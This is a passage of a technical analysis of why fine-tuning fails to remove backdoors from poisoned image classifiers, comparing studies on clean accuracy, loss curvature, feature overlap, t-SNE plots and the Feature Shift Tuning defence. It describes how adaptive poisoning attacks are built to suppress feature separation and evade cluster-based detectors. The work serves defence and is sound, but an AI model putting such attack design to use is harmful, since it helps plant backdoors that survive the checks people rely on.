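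Test accuracy is a reasonable measure of how well the network fit the tuning images before fine-tuning, because Min and colleagues set those images aside before they trained the backdoored networks. The network had not seen them, so it should have misclassified about 5% to 7% of them at the start, as it did the test images. Fine-tuning still failed to remove the backdoor at a 1% poisoning rate, even though the network did not already fit all the tuning images.

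The LC results fit the explanation even less well. Min and colleagues found that fine-tuning removed LC at a 5% poisoning rate but not at 1%, although clean accuracy was 0.1 points higher at 5%. The models could still differ in confidence, which accuracy doesn't measure. A direct test would run the same attack at several poisoning rates and compare the average leftover error on the tuning images.

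The choice of tuning images may, however, explain why Wu and colleagues, unlike Min and colleagues, found that LC at 5% survived fine-tuning. Wu's network classified 99% of the tuning images correctly, well above the accuracy this architecture normally reaches on new images, so it had almost certainly trained on them. Min's network would be expected to misclassify about 5.5% of its tuning images, rather than 1%, so fine-tuning had more errors to correct. But the groups also used different networks and learning rates, and nobody has compared tuning on images the network had trained on with tuning on new ones while holding everything else constant.

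#### Clean accuracy across attacks

Comparing attacks at a single poisoning rate also supports the explanation. The table combines results from Zhu and colleagues and Wei and colleagues for full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, all at a 10% poisoning rate. It adds two attacks, LF and Input-aware. LF uses a trigger that the attacker optimises within the low frequencies of the image, and Input-aware uses a generator network to make a different trigger for each image. CLA is a clean-label attack.

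| Attack | Zhu and colleagues: clean accuracy before | Zhu and colleagues: ASR after | Wei and colleagues: clean accuracy before | Wei and colleagues: ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 84.49% | 5.74% | 84.48% | 2.37% |
| CLA | 84.55% | 10.76% | not tested | not tested |
| BadNets | 91.82% | 1.70% | 91.32% | 1.48% |
| BadNets, shifted labels | 91.89% | 1.16% | not tested | not tested |
| WaNet | 92.80% | 1.26% | 91.25% | 17.10% |
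| SSBA | 92.88% | 90.04% | 92.88% | 74.79% |
| LF | 93.01% | 93.89% | 93.19% | 78.44% |
| Blended | 93.44% | 82.22% | 93.47% | 96.11% |
| Trojan | 93.47% | 35.50% | not tested | not tested |
| Input-aware | 94.03% | 65.85% | 90.67% | 1.72% |

After fine-tuning, the ASR was about 17% or lower in all nine networks with a clean accuracy of 92.80% or less, and at least 35% in all eight with 92.88% or more. Input-aware is the most interesting case because both studies used the same attack. The network that started at 94.03% clean accuracy kept most of its backdoor, while the one that started at 90.67% lost nearly all of it and gained 2.5 points of clean accuracy during tuning. This is consistent with fine-tuning removing a backdoor only when it has mistakes to correct.

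There are reasons to doubt this pattern. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, WaNet and SSBA differ by 0.08 points in clean accuracy but by 89 points in remaining ASR, so something else about these attacks must matter. The two studies also took their attack settings from the same benchmark, and some of the networks may be the same. The dividing line also doesn't hold in the experiments of Min and colleagues, who removed Blended and SSBA at a 10% poisoning rate from networks with a clean accuracy above 94%. Tuning on held-out images could explain part of that, but Min and colleagues also blended in the second picture at 20% strength, compared with 10% for Zhu and colleagues.

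The shifted-label version of BadNets also weakens the earlier argument that the share of poisoned images under each label determines whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor. Zheng and colleagues supported that argument by finding that 61% of the attack's ASR remained after fine-tuning. But Zhu and colleagues reduced it to 1% at the same poisoning rate, using five times as many clean images and twice the learning rate.

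#### The number of tuning images

Zhu and colleagues also varied the number of clean images, using the same networks and 10% poisoning rate. After fine-tuning on 500, 2,500 and 5,000 images, the ASR was 95%, 90% and 65% for SSBA, 99%, 94% and 69% for LF, and 70%, 66% and 10% for Input-aware. The formula for a single step divides the sum over clean images by N, so a larger set does not make each step larger. But 100 passes through 5,000 images take ten times as many steps as 100 passes through 500, and a network takes longer to fit a larger set, so the leftover error lasts longer. Trojan does not fit this explanation, since its ASR was 100%, 36% and 100%.

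### Weights that hardly move

Zhu and colleagues build on an earlier version of BackdoorBench and give the same explanation: the backdoored network has already learned the clean images in training, so fine-tuning on them can do little to change it. These two papers and the one by Wei and colleagues share authors, so their agreement is not fully independent.

To test the idea, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a network with a Blended backdoor on 2,500 images for 100 passes. The attack success rate fell only from 98% to 82%. They then measured the norm, or overall size, of the incoming weights for each of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer before and after tuning. Most norms had changed only slightly. The gradients for a first batch of 256 images were also very small.

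A neuron's weights can change while their norm stays the same, so an unchanged norm does not prove that the neuron is unchanged. The small gradients are better evidence, since they follow from a low leftover error. But this experiment used a poisoning rate of 10%, at which Wu and colleagues expect fine-tuning to change the weights a lot. The Blended network still fitted clean images well, and its backdoor survived. A poor fit may therefore make a backdoor easier to remove, but a high poisoning rate does not always produce a poor fit.

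Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison of norms for ten attacks at a 5% poisoning rate and again saw only minor changes, but they did not compare the two rates. Of the studies that attribute the failure to clean data the model already fits well, only the one by Wu and colleagues measured the same attack at two poisoning rates, and only for LC.

### Neurons that are silent on clean images

An older explanation concerns feature similarity. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu and colleagues argued in 2018 that a backdoor can occupy neurons that triggered images activate but clean images do not. If feature j is zero on every clean image, the gradient for the classifier's weight on that feature is

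−(1/N) Σ_i (y_ik − p_ik) · 0 = 0,

however many mistakes the network still makes. In full fine-tuning, a neuron with zero output usually passes no gradient back to its incoming weights either. Clean images then cannot change that part of the backdoor at all. This is why Fine-Pruning removes the least active neurons before tuning.

Later measurements give little support to the idea that backdoors depend mainly on silent neurons. Zhu and colleagues ranked neurons by how much adding the trigger to an image changed their activation. If the top-ranked neurons were silent on clean images, their gradients during fine-tuning should have been close to zero and clearly smaller than those of other neurons. The gradients did not differ significantly, at least for the Blended attack at a 10% poisoning rate.

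They also tested pruning without fine-tuning. Clean accuracy fell by 9 to 12 points, so the pruning must have removed much more than silent neurons. Yet the ASR stayed at 97% or higher for seven of the eight attacks and was 79% for SIG.

Against some attacks, fine-tuning worked much better on the pruned networks than on the original ones. It left an ASR of 8% for Blended, compared with 82% without pruning, and 20% for SSBA, compared with 90%. Pruning may have helped by damaging the network. A network that has lost 12 points of clean accuracy makes many mistakes on the tuning images, and correcting them moves the weights much further than fine-tuning the original network does. Pruning may also have removed part of the backdoor and left the rest easier to overwrite.

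The results are not consistent enough to decide between these readings. Against CLA, pruning before fine-tuning left an ASR of 79%, compared with 11% for fine-tuning alone. Wei and colleagues also tested pruning followed by fine-tuning at a 10% poisoning rate, and the ASR was still 99% for Blended and 84% for SSBA.

### The backdoor region

Wei and colleagues describe why fine-tuning fails in terms of two losses. The clean loss is the loss on clean images. The backdoor loss is the loss on triggered images with the target class treated as the correct label, so it is low as long as the backdoor works. A defender wants a low clean loss and a high backdoor loss, but fine-tuning minimises only the clean loss.

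They fine-tuned networks with BadNets, WaNet, Input-aware and SSBA backdoors on all the clean images available to them, so that a lack of data could not explain a failure. They then measured both losses along a straight line from the backdoored weights θ₀ through the fine-tuned weights θ₁ and the same distance beyond:

θ(u) = θ₀ + u(θ₁ − θ₀), with u from 0 to 2.

From u = 0 to u = 1, the clean loss fell, but the backdoor loss stayed low for every attack except BadNets. Slightly beyond u = 1, the backdoor loss rose sharply and the ASR dropped, while the clean loss hardly changed. Fine-tuning had evidently moved the weights in a useful direction but stopped while they were still in what Wei and colleagues call a "backdoor region".

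They explain the shape of the curves by assuming that the backdoored weights are a local minimum of the backdoor loss L_b. The slope there is zero, so the increase in the loss depends on its curvature:

L_b(θ(u)) − L_b(θ₀) ≈ (u²/2) dᵀHd,

where d = θ₁ − θ₀ and H is the matrix of second derivatives of L_b at θ₀. Moving twice as far raises the backdoor loss about four times as much. By the same rule, a tenth of the distance produces only a hundredth of the increase, so a small move hardly affects the backdoor.

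The assumption is a strong one, because training minimises the loss on the whole mixture of clean and poisoned images. For a dirty-label attack at poisoning rate r, training settles where the two slopes cancel:

(1 − r)∇L_c + r∇L_b = 0, or ∇L_c = −(r/(1 − r)) ∇L_b,

where L_c is the clean loss. If both slopes are zero, the assumption holds, and fine-tuning on the same clean images has no slope to follow. If they are not, they point in opposite directions, and a small step that lowers the clean loss must raise the backdoor loss. The factor r/(1 − r) is 0.11 at a poisoning rate of 10% and 0.01 at 1%. For a backdoor slope of a given size, clean images would therefore push against the backdoor eleven times as hard at the higher rate.

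This calculation is an idealisation and does not come from Wei and colleagues. It assumes that training has fully converged and that the defender's images are typical of the clean training data. It offers a reason why fine-tuning might get a stronger training signal at high poisoning rates, even in dirty-label attacks. The small differences in clean accuracy that Min and colleagues report suggest that the effect is modest, unless it appears mainly in the network's confidence.

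The width of the backdoor region also seems to matter, at least for BadNets. Wei and colleagues let an attacker train the network so that its loss stays low over a wider range of weights. Ordinary BadNets had an ASR of 1.5% after fine-tuning. This rose to 26%, 33% and 71% as the attacker made the region progressively flatter. These networks had a clean accuracy of 90% to 92% before tuning. In the comparison across attacks, fine-tuning had removed every backdoor at that level of accuracy. The same change in training made little difference to WaNet and made Blended somewhat easier to remove.

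Curvature also fails to predict which backdoors fine-tuning removes. Wu and colleagues measured it for several backdoors at a 10% poisoning rate and found that the loss on triggered images was flat around the weights for SIG but could be very steep for SSBA. Zhu and colleagues found that fine-tuning removed SIG and left SSBA in place, the opposite of what curvature would suggest. The direction in which clean images push the weights presumably matters as much as the curvature. Wei and colleagues show their curves for only one poisoning rate, 10% by default, so they do not establish whether the backdoor region is wider at 1%.

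## How backdoor and clean features overlap at low poisoning rates

Min and colleagues look for the cause in the features instead of the training signal, and argue that the poisoning rate affects where the feature extractor places triggered images. At a high rate, triggered images have their own features, which the classifier links to the target class, while at a low rate their features are nearly the same as those of clean images of the target class. They call this overlap entanglement.

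If this explanation is right, the backdoor is in different parts of the network at high and low poisoning rates. At high rates, triggered trucks have their own features, and the classifier's weights link those features to "airplane". Linear probing can change those weights. At low rates, the extractor gives triggered trucks the features of airplanes, so the classifier treats them like any other airplane, and the defender has to change the extractor.

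As evidence, Min and colleagues plotted the features of two ResNet-18 networks with Blended backdoors, one trained at a 10% poisoning rate and the other at 1%. The extractor turns each image into 512 numbers, so they used t-SNE, a method that arranges high-dimensional points in two dimensions, keeping near neighbours together as far as possible. They plotted half of the CIFAR-10 test set, with a colour for each class and black for triggered images. At 10%, the triggered images formed a separate cluster from the clean images of the target class, but at 1% the two groups mixed. They stayed mixed after full fine-tuning of the 1% network, and the ASR was still 82%.

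Min and colleagues don't explain how the poisoning rate produces this difference. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) offer a possible reason in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. As the number of triggered images grows, the trigger becomes statistically more significant, and the network learns a strong signal for it. In a batch of 128 training images, about 13 carry the trigger at a 10% rate but only about one at 1%. A strong signal would shift the features of every triggered image far in the same direction, away from all the clean images, while a weak one might only move the features of a triggered truck image into the region occupied by clean airplane images.

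### Why overlap defeats linear probing

A linear classifier divides the feature space into one region per class. Each region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so the region also contains every weighted average of its points. The convex hull of some points is the set of all their weighted averages. For three points in a plane, the hull is the filled triangle between them.

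Suppose the classifier correctly labels clean airplanes with features z₁, …, z_n, and a triggered truck has a feature vector z′ inside their convex hull:

z′ = Σ_i λ_i z_i, with every λ_i ≥ 0 and Σ_i λ_i = 1.

Because the classifier labels the airplanes correctly, the score of the target class t exceeds that of any other class c on each of them, so (w_t − w_c)·z_i > 0 for every i. Then

(w_t − w_c)·z′ = Σ_i λ_i (w_t − w_c)·z_i > 0,

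and the triggered truck also goes to the target class. (A constant bias for each class makes no difference, because the λ_i add up to 1.)

Suppose a linear classifier takes two features as input. Three clean airplanes have features (4, 1), (6, 1) and (5, 4), and a triggered truck has features (5, 2), which is their average. Whatever the classifier's weights, its airplane score minus its truck score for the triggered truck is the average of that difference for the three airplanes. It therefore can't classify the triggered truck as a truck without misclassifying at least one of the airplanes, even if the defender trains it from scratch.

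In a real network, a triggered image will rarely lie exactly inside the hull of the defender's images. The defender in the main CIFAR-10 experiments has about 100 clean airplanes, and their hull has at most 99 dimensions in a space of 512. But a weaker version of the argument covers images close to the hull. Write d = w_t − w_c, let m be the smallest lead on any of the correctly labelled airplanes, and let ε be the distance from z′ to the hull. Then

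d·z′ ≥ m − ‖d‖ε.

The lead can turn negative only if m/‖d‖, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest of these airplanes, is smaller than ε. Training on clean images tends to move the boundary away from the airplanes, so linear probing is unlikely to remove the backdoor when ε is small, even though a classifier that would remove it may exist.

### Separate features do not remove the backdoor

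Min and colleagues write that separate backdoor features "could be easily purified" by tuning only the classifier. The convexity argument doesn't establish this. If the features are separate, some classifier may label both clean and triggered images correctly, but the defender trains only on clean images, and a classifier that keeps the backdoor may fit those equally well.

We can see the difference by adding three clean trucks to the example, at (1, 5), (1, 7) and (2, 6), and a third feature that is zero on every clean image. The backdoored classifier's "airplane" lead is 2a − b + 2c for an image with features (a, b, c). The classifier labels all six clean images correctly. The table compares three possible positions for the triggered truck.

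| Position of the triggered truck | Features | "Airplane" lead before tuning | Effect of linear probing on the six clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the airplanes | (5, 2, 0) | 8 | Cannot make the lead negative without misclassifying an airplane |
| Separate, using the same features as clean trucks | (6, 10, 0) | 2 | Makes the lead negative in two steps, at a learning rate of 0.5 |
| Separate, using a feature of its own | (1, 5, 8) | 13 | Cannot change the 16 points that come from the third feature |

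The truck at (6, 10, 0) shares large features with the clean trucks, so correcting the small remaining errors on those trucks also lowers its "airplane" score. For the truck at (1, 5, 8), the first two features contribute −3 to the lead and the third contributes 16. Clean images never change the weight on the third feature, so the network would classify this truck correctly only if the contribution from the first two fell below −16. At that point, it would give a clean truck at (1, 5, 0) a probability of about one in nine million of being an airplane, and the remaining error on such trucks would be close to zero long before then.

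The same problem can arise even when every neuron is active on clean images. If two neurons always have equal activations on clean images but different ones on triggered images, the backdoor can depend on the difference between them. Both neurons receive gradients, but training the classifier on clean images never changes how it weighs that difference. Zhu and colleagues' finding that backdoor neurons have ordinary gradients therefore doesn't rule out a backdoor in a direction along which clean images have no component.

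A low poisoning rate also doesn't always force a backdoor to share features with clean images. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that an attacker can plant a backdoor with one poisoned example, placed along a single direction, with limited effect on the clean task. Clean images may not use that direction, just as they don't use the third feature in the example.

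Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, studied orthogonality, a property related to overlap, across 14 attacks and 12 defences. A backdoor is orthogonal if its gradients are at right angles to those of the clean task. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that the 2024 study found existing defences particularly weak against attacks with low orthogonality, which supports the idea that overlap makes backdoors harder to remove. For plain fine-tuning, though, one would expect high orthogonality to be a problem too, because small steps on the clean loss then hardly change the backdoor loss.

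Separation therefore cannot fully explain why linear probing works at a 10% poisoning rate. The triggered images must also share enough features with clean images of other classes for training on clean data to shift the model's predictions for them away from the target class. This is plausible for Blended, since the original truck remains visible under the faint second picture, but Min and colleagues did not measure it.

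### Resetting the classifier

To test their explanation, Min and colleagues forced the features to shift in two ways. Both first replace the classifier's weights with random ones. FE-tuning then freezes the classifier and trains only the feature extractor, which has to produce features that work with those weights. FT-init trains both parts together. Each method ran for 100 passes through the clean images at a learning rate of 0.01.

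The averages below cover BadNets, Blended, SSBA and LC on CIFAR-10, at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%.

| Method | Classifier | Feature extractor | Average ASR | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | unchanged | unchanged | 89.9% | 94.7% |
| Linear probing | trained | frozen | 90.9% | 94.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | trained | trained | 74.4% | 92.6% |
| FT-init | reset, then trained | trained | 52.6% | 93.6% |
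| FE-tuning | reset, then frozen | trained | 15.1% | 91.8% |

ASR was about 76 points lower after FE-tuning than after linear probing, and about 22 points lower after FT-init than after full fine-tuning. (Min and colleagues give drops of 77.70 and 35.61 points in their text, which do not match their table.) FE-tuning reduced clean accuracy by 2.9 points, compared with 1.0 for FT-init. FE-tuning's fixed random weights make the clean images harder to fit because only the extractor can adapt.

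The FT-init results are better evidence of overlap than the plots. The new classifier has never been trained on a triggered image labelled "airplane", so it can't have learned to link the trigger to that class directly. If the backdoor returns while the network trains on clean images, the triggered images must share features with clean airplanes. A random classifier could also assign triggered images to the target class by chance, but this should happen in only about one network in ten. An average ASR of 53% therefore suggests considerable overlap in many of these networks.

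The two groups can overlap in this sense without mixing. A new classifier will label triggered images "airplane" even when they form a separate group, as long as they resemble airplanes more than any other class.

Comparing FE-tuning with FT-init separates two effects of the reset. Both methods discard the old classifier and start with large errors on clean images. If the new scores are all close to zero, each of the ten classes gets a probability of about 10%, so the error on the correct class is about 0.9. Under FT-init, the classifier can make much of the correction by learning where the extractor already puts airplanes, which is also where it puts triggered trucks. Under FE-tuning, the extractor has to make the whole correction. The gap between 53% and 15% is good evidence that the features have to move.

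The benefit of a reset is weaker evidence that overlap makes low poisoning rates difficult. Wu and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues, who attribute the difficulty to the model's small remaining error on clean images, would also expect a reset to help, because it makes that error large again. A comparison across poisoning rates would be more informative. Min and colleagues report both methods at 5%, 1% and 0.5%, and for two more attacks, but not at 10% or above. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after tuning.

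| Attack | FE-tuning, 5% | FE-tuning, 1% | FE-tuning, 0.5% | FT-init, 5% | FT-init, 1% | FT-init, 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.70% | 3.18% | 7.41% | 20.02% | 16.72% | 79.32% |
| Blended | 11.19% | 8.50% | 6.48% | 60.94% | 61.23% | 49.80% |
| SSBA | 11.21% | 5.58% | 2.50% | 43.67% | 21.04% | 6.69% |
| WaNet | 1.12% | 1.20% | 1.13% | 0.86% | 0.67% | 0.69% |
| SIG | 21.66% | 1.73% | 3.01% | 55.76% | 52.96% | 69.08% |
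| LC | 35.68% | 64.97% | 22.22% | 60.01% | 89.86% | 96.16% |

If overlap increases as the poisoning rate falls, FT-init should leave more of the backdoor in place at 0.5% than at 5%. It did for BadNets and LC, and to a lesser extent for SIG. But for Blended, the attack in the plots, the ASR after FT-init was 61% at 5% poisoning and only 50% at 0.5%. Part of this drop occurred because the attack was weaker before tuning, but the share of the original ASR that survived also fell, from 61% to 54%. For SSBA, that share fell from 45% to 13%. Overlap may therefore increase mostly before the rate falls to 5%, or may not increase for every attack.

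The plots after tuning do not help much to decide this, because any method that removed the backdoor without ruining clean accuracy would produce some separation between triggered images and clean airplanes. If a network classifies triggered trucks as trucks and clean airplanes as airplanes, their features must lie in different regions. FE-tuning produced this separation in the 1% Blended network, and Min and colleagues take it as confirmation that moving the features removes the backdoor.

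FE-tuning also fails on GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset, where the ASR of Blended was still between 82% and 96% after tuning at the same three poisoning rates. At the 1% rate, the ASR rose as tuning continued with both FE-tuning and FT-init, which Min and colleagues interpret as the network gradually recovering its old backdoor features. A random classifier forces the features to move, but tuning on clean images doesn't ensure that the features of triggered images move away from those of clean target-class images.

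### What t-SNE plots can hide

A t-SNE plot can misrepresent how far apart two groups are. For each point x_i, the method converts distances into probabilities that another point x_j is its neighbour:

P(j | i) = exp(−‖x_j − x_i‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−‖x_k − x_i‖² / 2σ_i²),

where σ_i sets how far the neighbourhood of x_i extends. It then arranges points on the page so that their neighbour probabilities are similar. If one adds the same constant C to every squared distance, the numerator and every term of the denominator shrink by the same factor, exp(−C/2σ_i²), which cancels out. The plot does not change.

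The separate cluster at a 10% poisoning rate might be much less distinct than it looks in the t-SNE plot. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that the same plot can come from strongly or barely separated data. The proof uses the fact that adding the same constant to every squared distance between different points doesn't change t-SNE's output. Suppose two points in the same cluster have a squared distance of 1, and two points in different clusters have a squared distance of 4. Adding 1,000 gives 1,001 and 1,004, so all points are almost equally far apart, but t-SNE still produces the same two clusters.

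t-SNE can also hide real structure. Bergam and colleagues cite earlier work on real datasets whose clear clusters t-SNE failed to show, and in their own experiments it often absorbed distant outliers into the main clusters. They also prove that when all the points are almost equally far apart, tiny changes in the distances can produce completely different plots. However, earlier theory shows that t-SNE correctly displays round, well-separated clusters. t-SNE alone seems unlikely to have created the difference between the two Blended networks, but one plot of each doesn't measure how large that difference is.

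Linear probing relies on a flat boundary to separate two groups of points, and such a boundary can exist even when the groups look mixed in a t-SNE plot. For example, consider two round clouds of points in 512 dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension, whose centres are 4 apart along a single dimension. The typical distance between two points is 32.0 within a cloud and 32.2 between clouds, so many points have near neighbours in the other cloud. Yet a flat boundary halfway between the clouds puts about 98% of each on the correct side. Network features are less regular than this, but they could be separable in the same way even if the plot looks mixed.

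The overlap also depends on the attack. Qi and colleagues made similar plots for six ordinary attacks and found that backdoor and clean features separated least under Blended. Min and colleagues used Blended to illustrate entanglement, so their example is the attack most likely to show it.

### Measuring the separation

Defences have long relied on triggered images having separate features. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), a simple algorithm that split the features for each label into two clusters almost always put poisoned and clean images in different ones (more than 99% of the time). The same work uses the silhouette score to judge whether two clusters fit the data. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other points in its own group and b its average distance to the points in the other group. The score is

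s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

averaged over all points. It is close to 1 for compact groups that lie far apart, and close to 0 for groups that barely separate.

Qi and colleagues computed this score for attacks that poisoned 150 CIFAR-10 training images, a rate of 0.3%. They compared the poisoned and clean training images that had the target label in ResNet-20, which has 64 features in its last hidden layer. The table lists their scores beside the full fine-tuning results that Min and colleagues report for the same four attacks at a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

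| Attack | Silhouette score at 0.3% | ASR before tuning at 0.5% | ASR after full fine-tuning at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.47 | 100% | 99% |
| LC | 0.40 | 100% | 100% |
| SSBA | 0.39 | 50% | 13% |
| Blended | 0.26 | 92% | 76% |

Full fine-tuning hardly affected BadNets, whose features were the most separate from clean features, but it removed some of the ASR of Blended, whose features were the least separate. If overlap were the main obstacle to removal, BadNets should have been the easier one to remove. The results fit better with the idea that clean images do little to change a backdoor whose features lie in their own direction. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different networks and attack settings, and features measured on training images may separate more than those of new test images.

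Qi and colleagues also tested whether using fewer poisoned images would remove the separation. They used SPECTRE, a defence that looks for a small group of unusual features under each label. With 150, 100 and 50 Blended images in the training set, it found 96%, 97% and 84% of them, respectively. They concluded that "simply reducing poison rate is not sufficient" to suppress the separation. In their t-SNE plots, SIG and WaNet images also formed separate clusters at a 2% poisoning rate, well within the range that Min and colleagues describe as low.

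Other results from the same study suggest that separation does increase with the poisoning rate. When the number of Blended images rose from 150 to 300, the share of them that Activation Clustering found rose from 0% to 85%. For SCAn, a defence that tests whether the features under one label look like a mixture of two groups, the share rose from 0% to 95%. But these methods find a larger cluster more easily even at the same distance from the clean images, so the detection rates depend on cluster size as well as distance.

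A different measurement, at 1% poisoning, gives little sign of entanglement. In *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) took 1,000 clean images of the target class, airplane, and found each one's nearest neighbours in feature space among 800 images from every class and 800 triggered images. They define the entanglement ratio as the share of neighbours that carry the trigger. In ResNet-18 networks with standard supervised training, this share was not significantly different from the share belonging to any non-target class, such as truck or dog.

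This result disagrees with the 1% plot, although both groups used ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 and the same poisoning rate. The triggers may explain the disagreement, since Li and colleagues used a patch, a change to the image's frequencies and a generated pattern, but not Blended. Their CIFAR-10 networks also classified only about 82% of clean images correctly, so these networks may have learned rather different features from the ones Min and colleagues trained.

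Li and colleagues found strong overlap in contrastive learning, which trains the extractor without labels by giving altered copies of the same image similar features and different images different ones. In one CIFAR-100 network, about 31% of the neighbours of clean target-class images carried the trigger, roughly as many as belonged to the target class. The overlap also made the backdoor harder to remove by pruning. In a network trained with labels, removing about 240 neurons lowered the attack success rate (ASR) to zero with an acceptable loss of clean accuracy. In the contrastive network, ASR and clean accuracy fell together, and a successful defence had to remove almost all the neurons. This supports the claim that real entanglement protects a backdoor, but the entanglement came from the training method, and the poisoning rate was fixed at 1%.

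A high poisoning rate doesn't guarantee that backdoor and clean features separate. *FLARE* (2024) compares t-SNE plots from different layers at a 10% rate. With the shifted-label version of BadNets, triggered and clean images separated in the early and middle layers but less clearly in the deeper ones. With a shifted-label version of WaNet, the two did not separate clearly in most layers. Zhu and colleagues used full fine-tuning to remove the shifted-label BadNets backdoor almost completely at this rate, so weak separation in the deep layers may not prevent removal.

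None of these studies computes a separation score for the same attack and network at both 1% and 10% poisoning, the comparison needed to test the entanglement explanation. A linear boundary fitted at each rate between triggered and clean target-class test images would be more relevant to linear probing than t-SNE or the silhouette score. In the two-cloud example, the silhouette score would be only about 0.01, even though a flat boundary separates the clouds almost completely.

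### Attacks built to reduce the separation

Qi and colleagues also designed two attacks, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, that suppress the separation between backdoor and clean features at a low poisoning rate. The attacker adds the trigger to some images but leaves their labels correct. The trigger alone then no longer reliably predicts the target class, so the network has to combine it with other features of the image. The triggers in the training images are also weaker and more varied than the one the attacker uses later, so that the full trigger still works despite the correctly labelled images.

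With 150 mislabelled images each, the attacks had success rates of 77% and 98% on CIFAR-10, and their silhouette scores were 0.11 and 0.09. Four defences that rely on finding separate clusters all failed. When Qi and colleagues fitted the best linear boundary between poisoned and clean images, the two groups were much closer together than in ordinary attacks but still differed. The attacks became much easier to detect with 1,000 mislabelled images, or 2% of the training set.

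These attacks can vary overlap while keeping the poisoning rate low. Min and colleagues tested Adaptive-Blend at 0.3% and confirmed in a t-SNE plot that triggered and clean features overlapped closely. FE-tuning reduced the ASR from 83% to 10%, and FT-init reduced it to 49%. For ordinary Blended at 0.5%, the same methods reduced the ASR to 6% and 50%, respectively. The attack designed to increase overlap was therefore only slightly harder to remove. Ordinary Blended may already overlap so much at 0.5% that the extra measures add little, or overlap may matter less than Min and colleagues suggest. They do not report linear probing or full fine-tuning for Adaptive-Blend, which would have tested their explanation more directly.

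Qi and colleagues tested their attacks against Neural Attention Distillation, which includes a fine-tuning step. After the defense, the attack success rate was 10% for Adaptive-Blend versus 5% for ordinary Blended, and 20% for Adaptive-Patch versus 3% for BadNets. Clean accuracy fell from about 92% to between 81% and 83% in all four cases, a much larger loss than Min and colleagues would accept. Reduced separation between backdoor and clean features may explain why the adaptive attacks survived better, but Adaptive-Patch also uses different patches from BadNets, which may account for part of the larger gap between those two.

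## Feature Shift Tuning: moving the classifier away from its old weights

On CIFAR-10, FE-tuning weakened most backdoors but lowered clean accuracy, because its classifier stayed random. FT-init lost less accuracy but left more than half of the ASR in place at low poisoning rates. Feature Shift Tuning (FST), Min and colleagues' defence, trains a new classifier as FT-init does, but adds a penalty that keeps its weights away from the old classifier's.

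### The algorithm

Let w_ori be the weights of the backdoored classifier, w the weights of the new one, and θ the weights of the feature extractor. FST minimises

L(θ, w) + α⟨w, w_ori⟩, subject to ‖w‖ = ‖w_ori‖,

where L is the usual classification loss on the defender's clean images and α sets the strength of the penalty. (It has nothing to do with the blend ratio of the Blended attack.) The inner product ⟨w, w_ori⟩ multiplies each new weight by the old weight in the same position and adds up the results over all classes. The norm ‖w‖ is the overall size of the weights, treated as one long list. Since the two norms are equal, the inner product depends only on the angle between the lists. It is largest when w equals w_ori, zero when they are at right angles, and most negative when w = −w_ori.

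The algorithm has five steps:

1. Save w_ori and replace the classifier's weights with random numbers. Leave the extractor as it is.
2. Take a batch of clean images and compute the gradients of L for θ and w.
3. Add αw_ori, the gradient of the penalty, to the gradient for w. The penalty does not contain θ, so the extractor's gradient comes from the clean images alone.
4. Update θ and w.
5. Multiply w by ‖w_ori‖/‖w‖, so that it has the same norm as the old classifier. Return to step 2.

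For CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues use α = 0.2, a learning rate of 0.01, momentum of 0.9 and ten passes through 1,000 images, which is 80 steps in batches of 128.

The reset alone makes the new classifier very different from the old one. ResNet-18 has 512 features and CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so w contains 5,120 numbers, and two random vectors of that length are almost always nearly orthogonal. But FT-init starts from the same point and often recovers the backdoor. The penalty matters during the training that follows, because the extractor still produces its old features and the quickest way to fit clean images is to rebuild a classifier similar to the old one.

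The penalty is strong enough to prevent this. Each step moves w away from w_ori by 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 times the length of w_ori, or about 0.02 times with momentum. Over 80 steps at a constant learning rate, this adds up to 1.6 times the length of w_ori. Without an opposing gradient from the loss on clean images, w would end up well over 90 degrees from w_ori.

Without the norm constraint, the network could lower the penalty indefinitely by making w larger in the direction opposite to w_ori, while the extractor adapted to keep the clean loss low. Min and colleagues add the constraint to stop the penalty from dominating.

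FST includes both simpler methods as special cases. Freezing w after the reset gives FE-tuning, while setting α to zero and dropping the constraint gives FT-init.

### One update in two dimensions

A small example shows how the penalty forces the features to move. Suppose there are two classes, airplane and truck, and w holds two numbers, so that w·φ(x) is the lead of "airplane" over "truck" for image x. The old classifier is w_ori = (3, 4), with a norm of 5, and the new one starts at w = (5, 0). A clean airplane has the features (0, 1). Its lead was 4 under the old classifier but is 0 under the new one, so the new classifier gives it a 50% probability of being an airplane.

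The remaining error is 0.5, so the gradient of the clean loss with respect to w is −0.5 × (0, 1) = (0, −0.5). With α = 0.2, the penalty adds 0.2 × (3, 4) = (0.6, 0.8) to the gradient. The table shows one step at a learning rate of 0.5.

| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for w | (0, −0.5) | (0.6, 0.3) |
| w after the step | (5, 0.25) | (4.7, −0.15) |
| w after rescaling to norm 5 | (4.99, 0.25) | (5.00, −0.16) |
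| ⟨w, w_ori⟩, previously 15 | 16.0 | 14.4 |
| "Airplane" lead with the same features, previously 0 | 0.25 | −0.16 |

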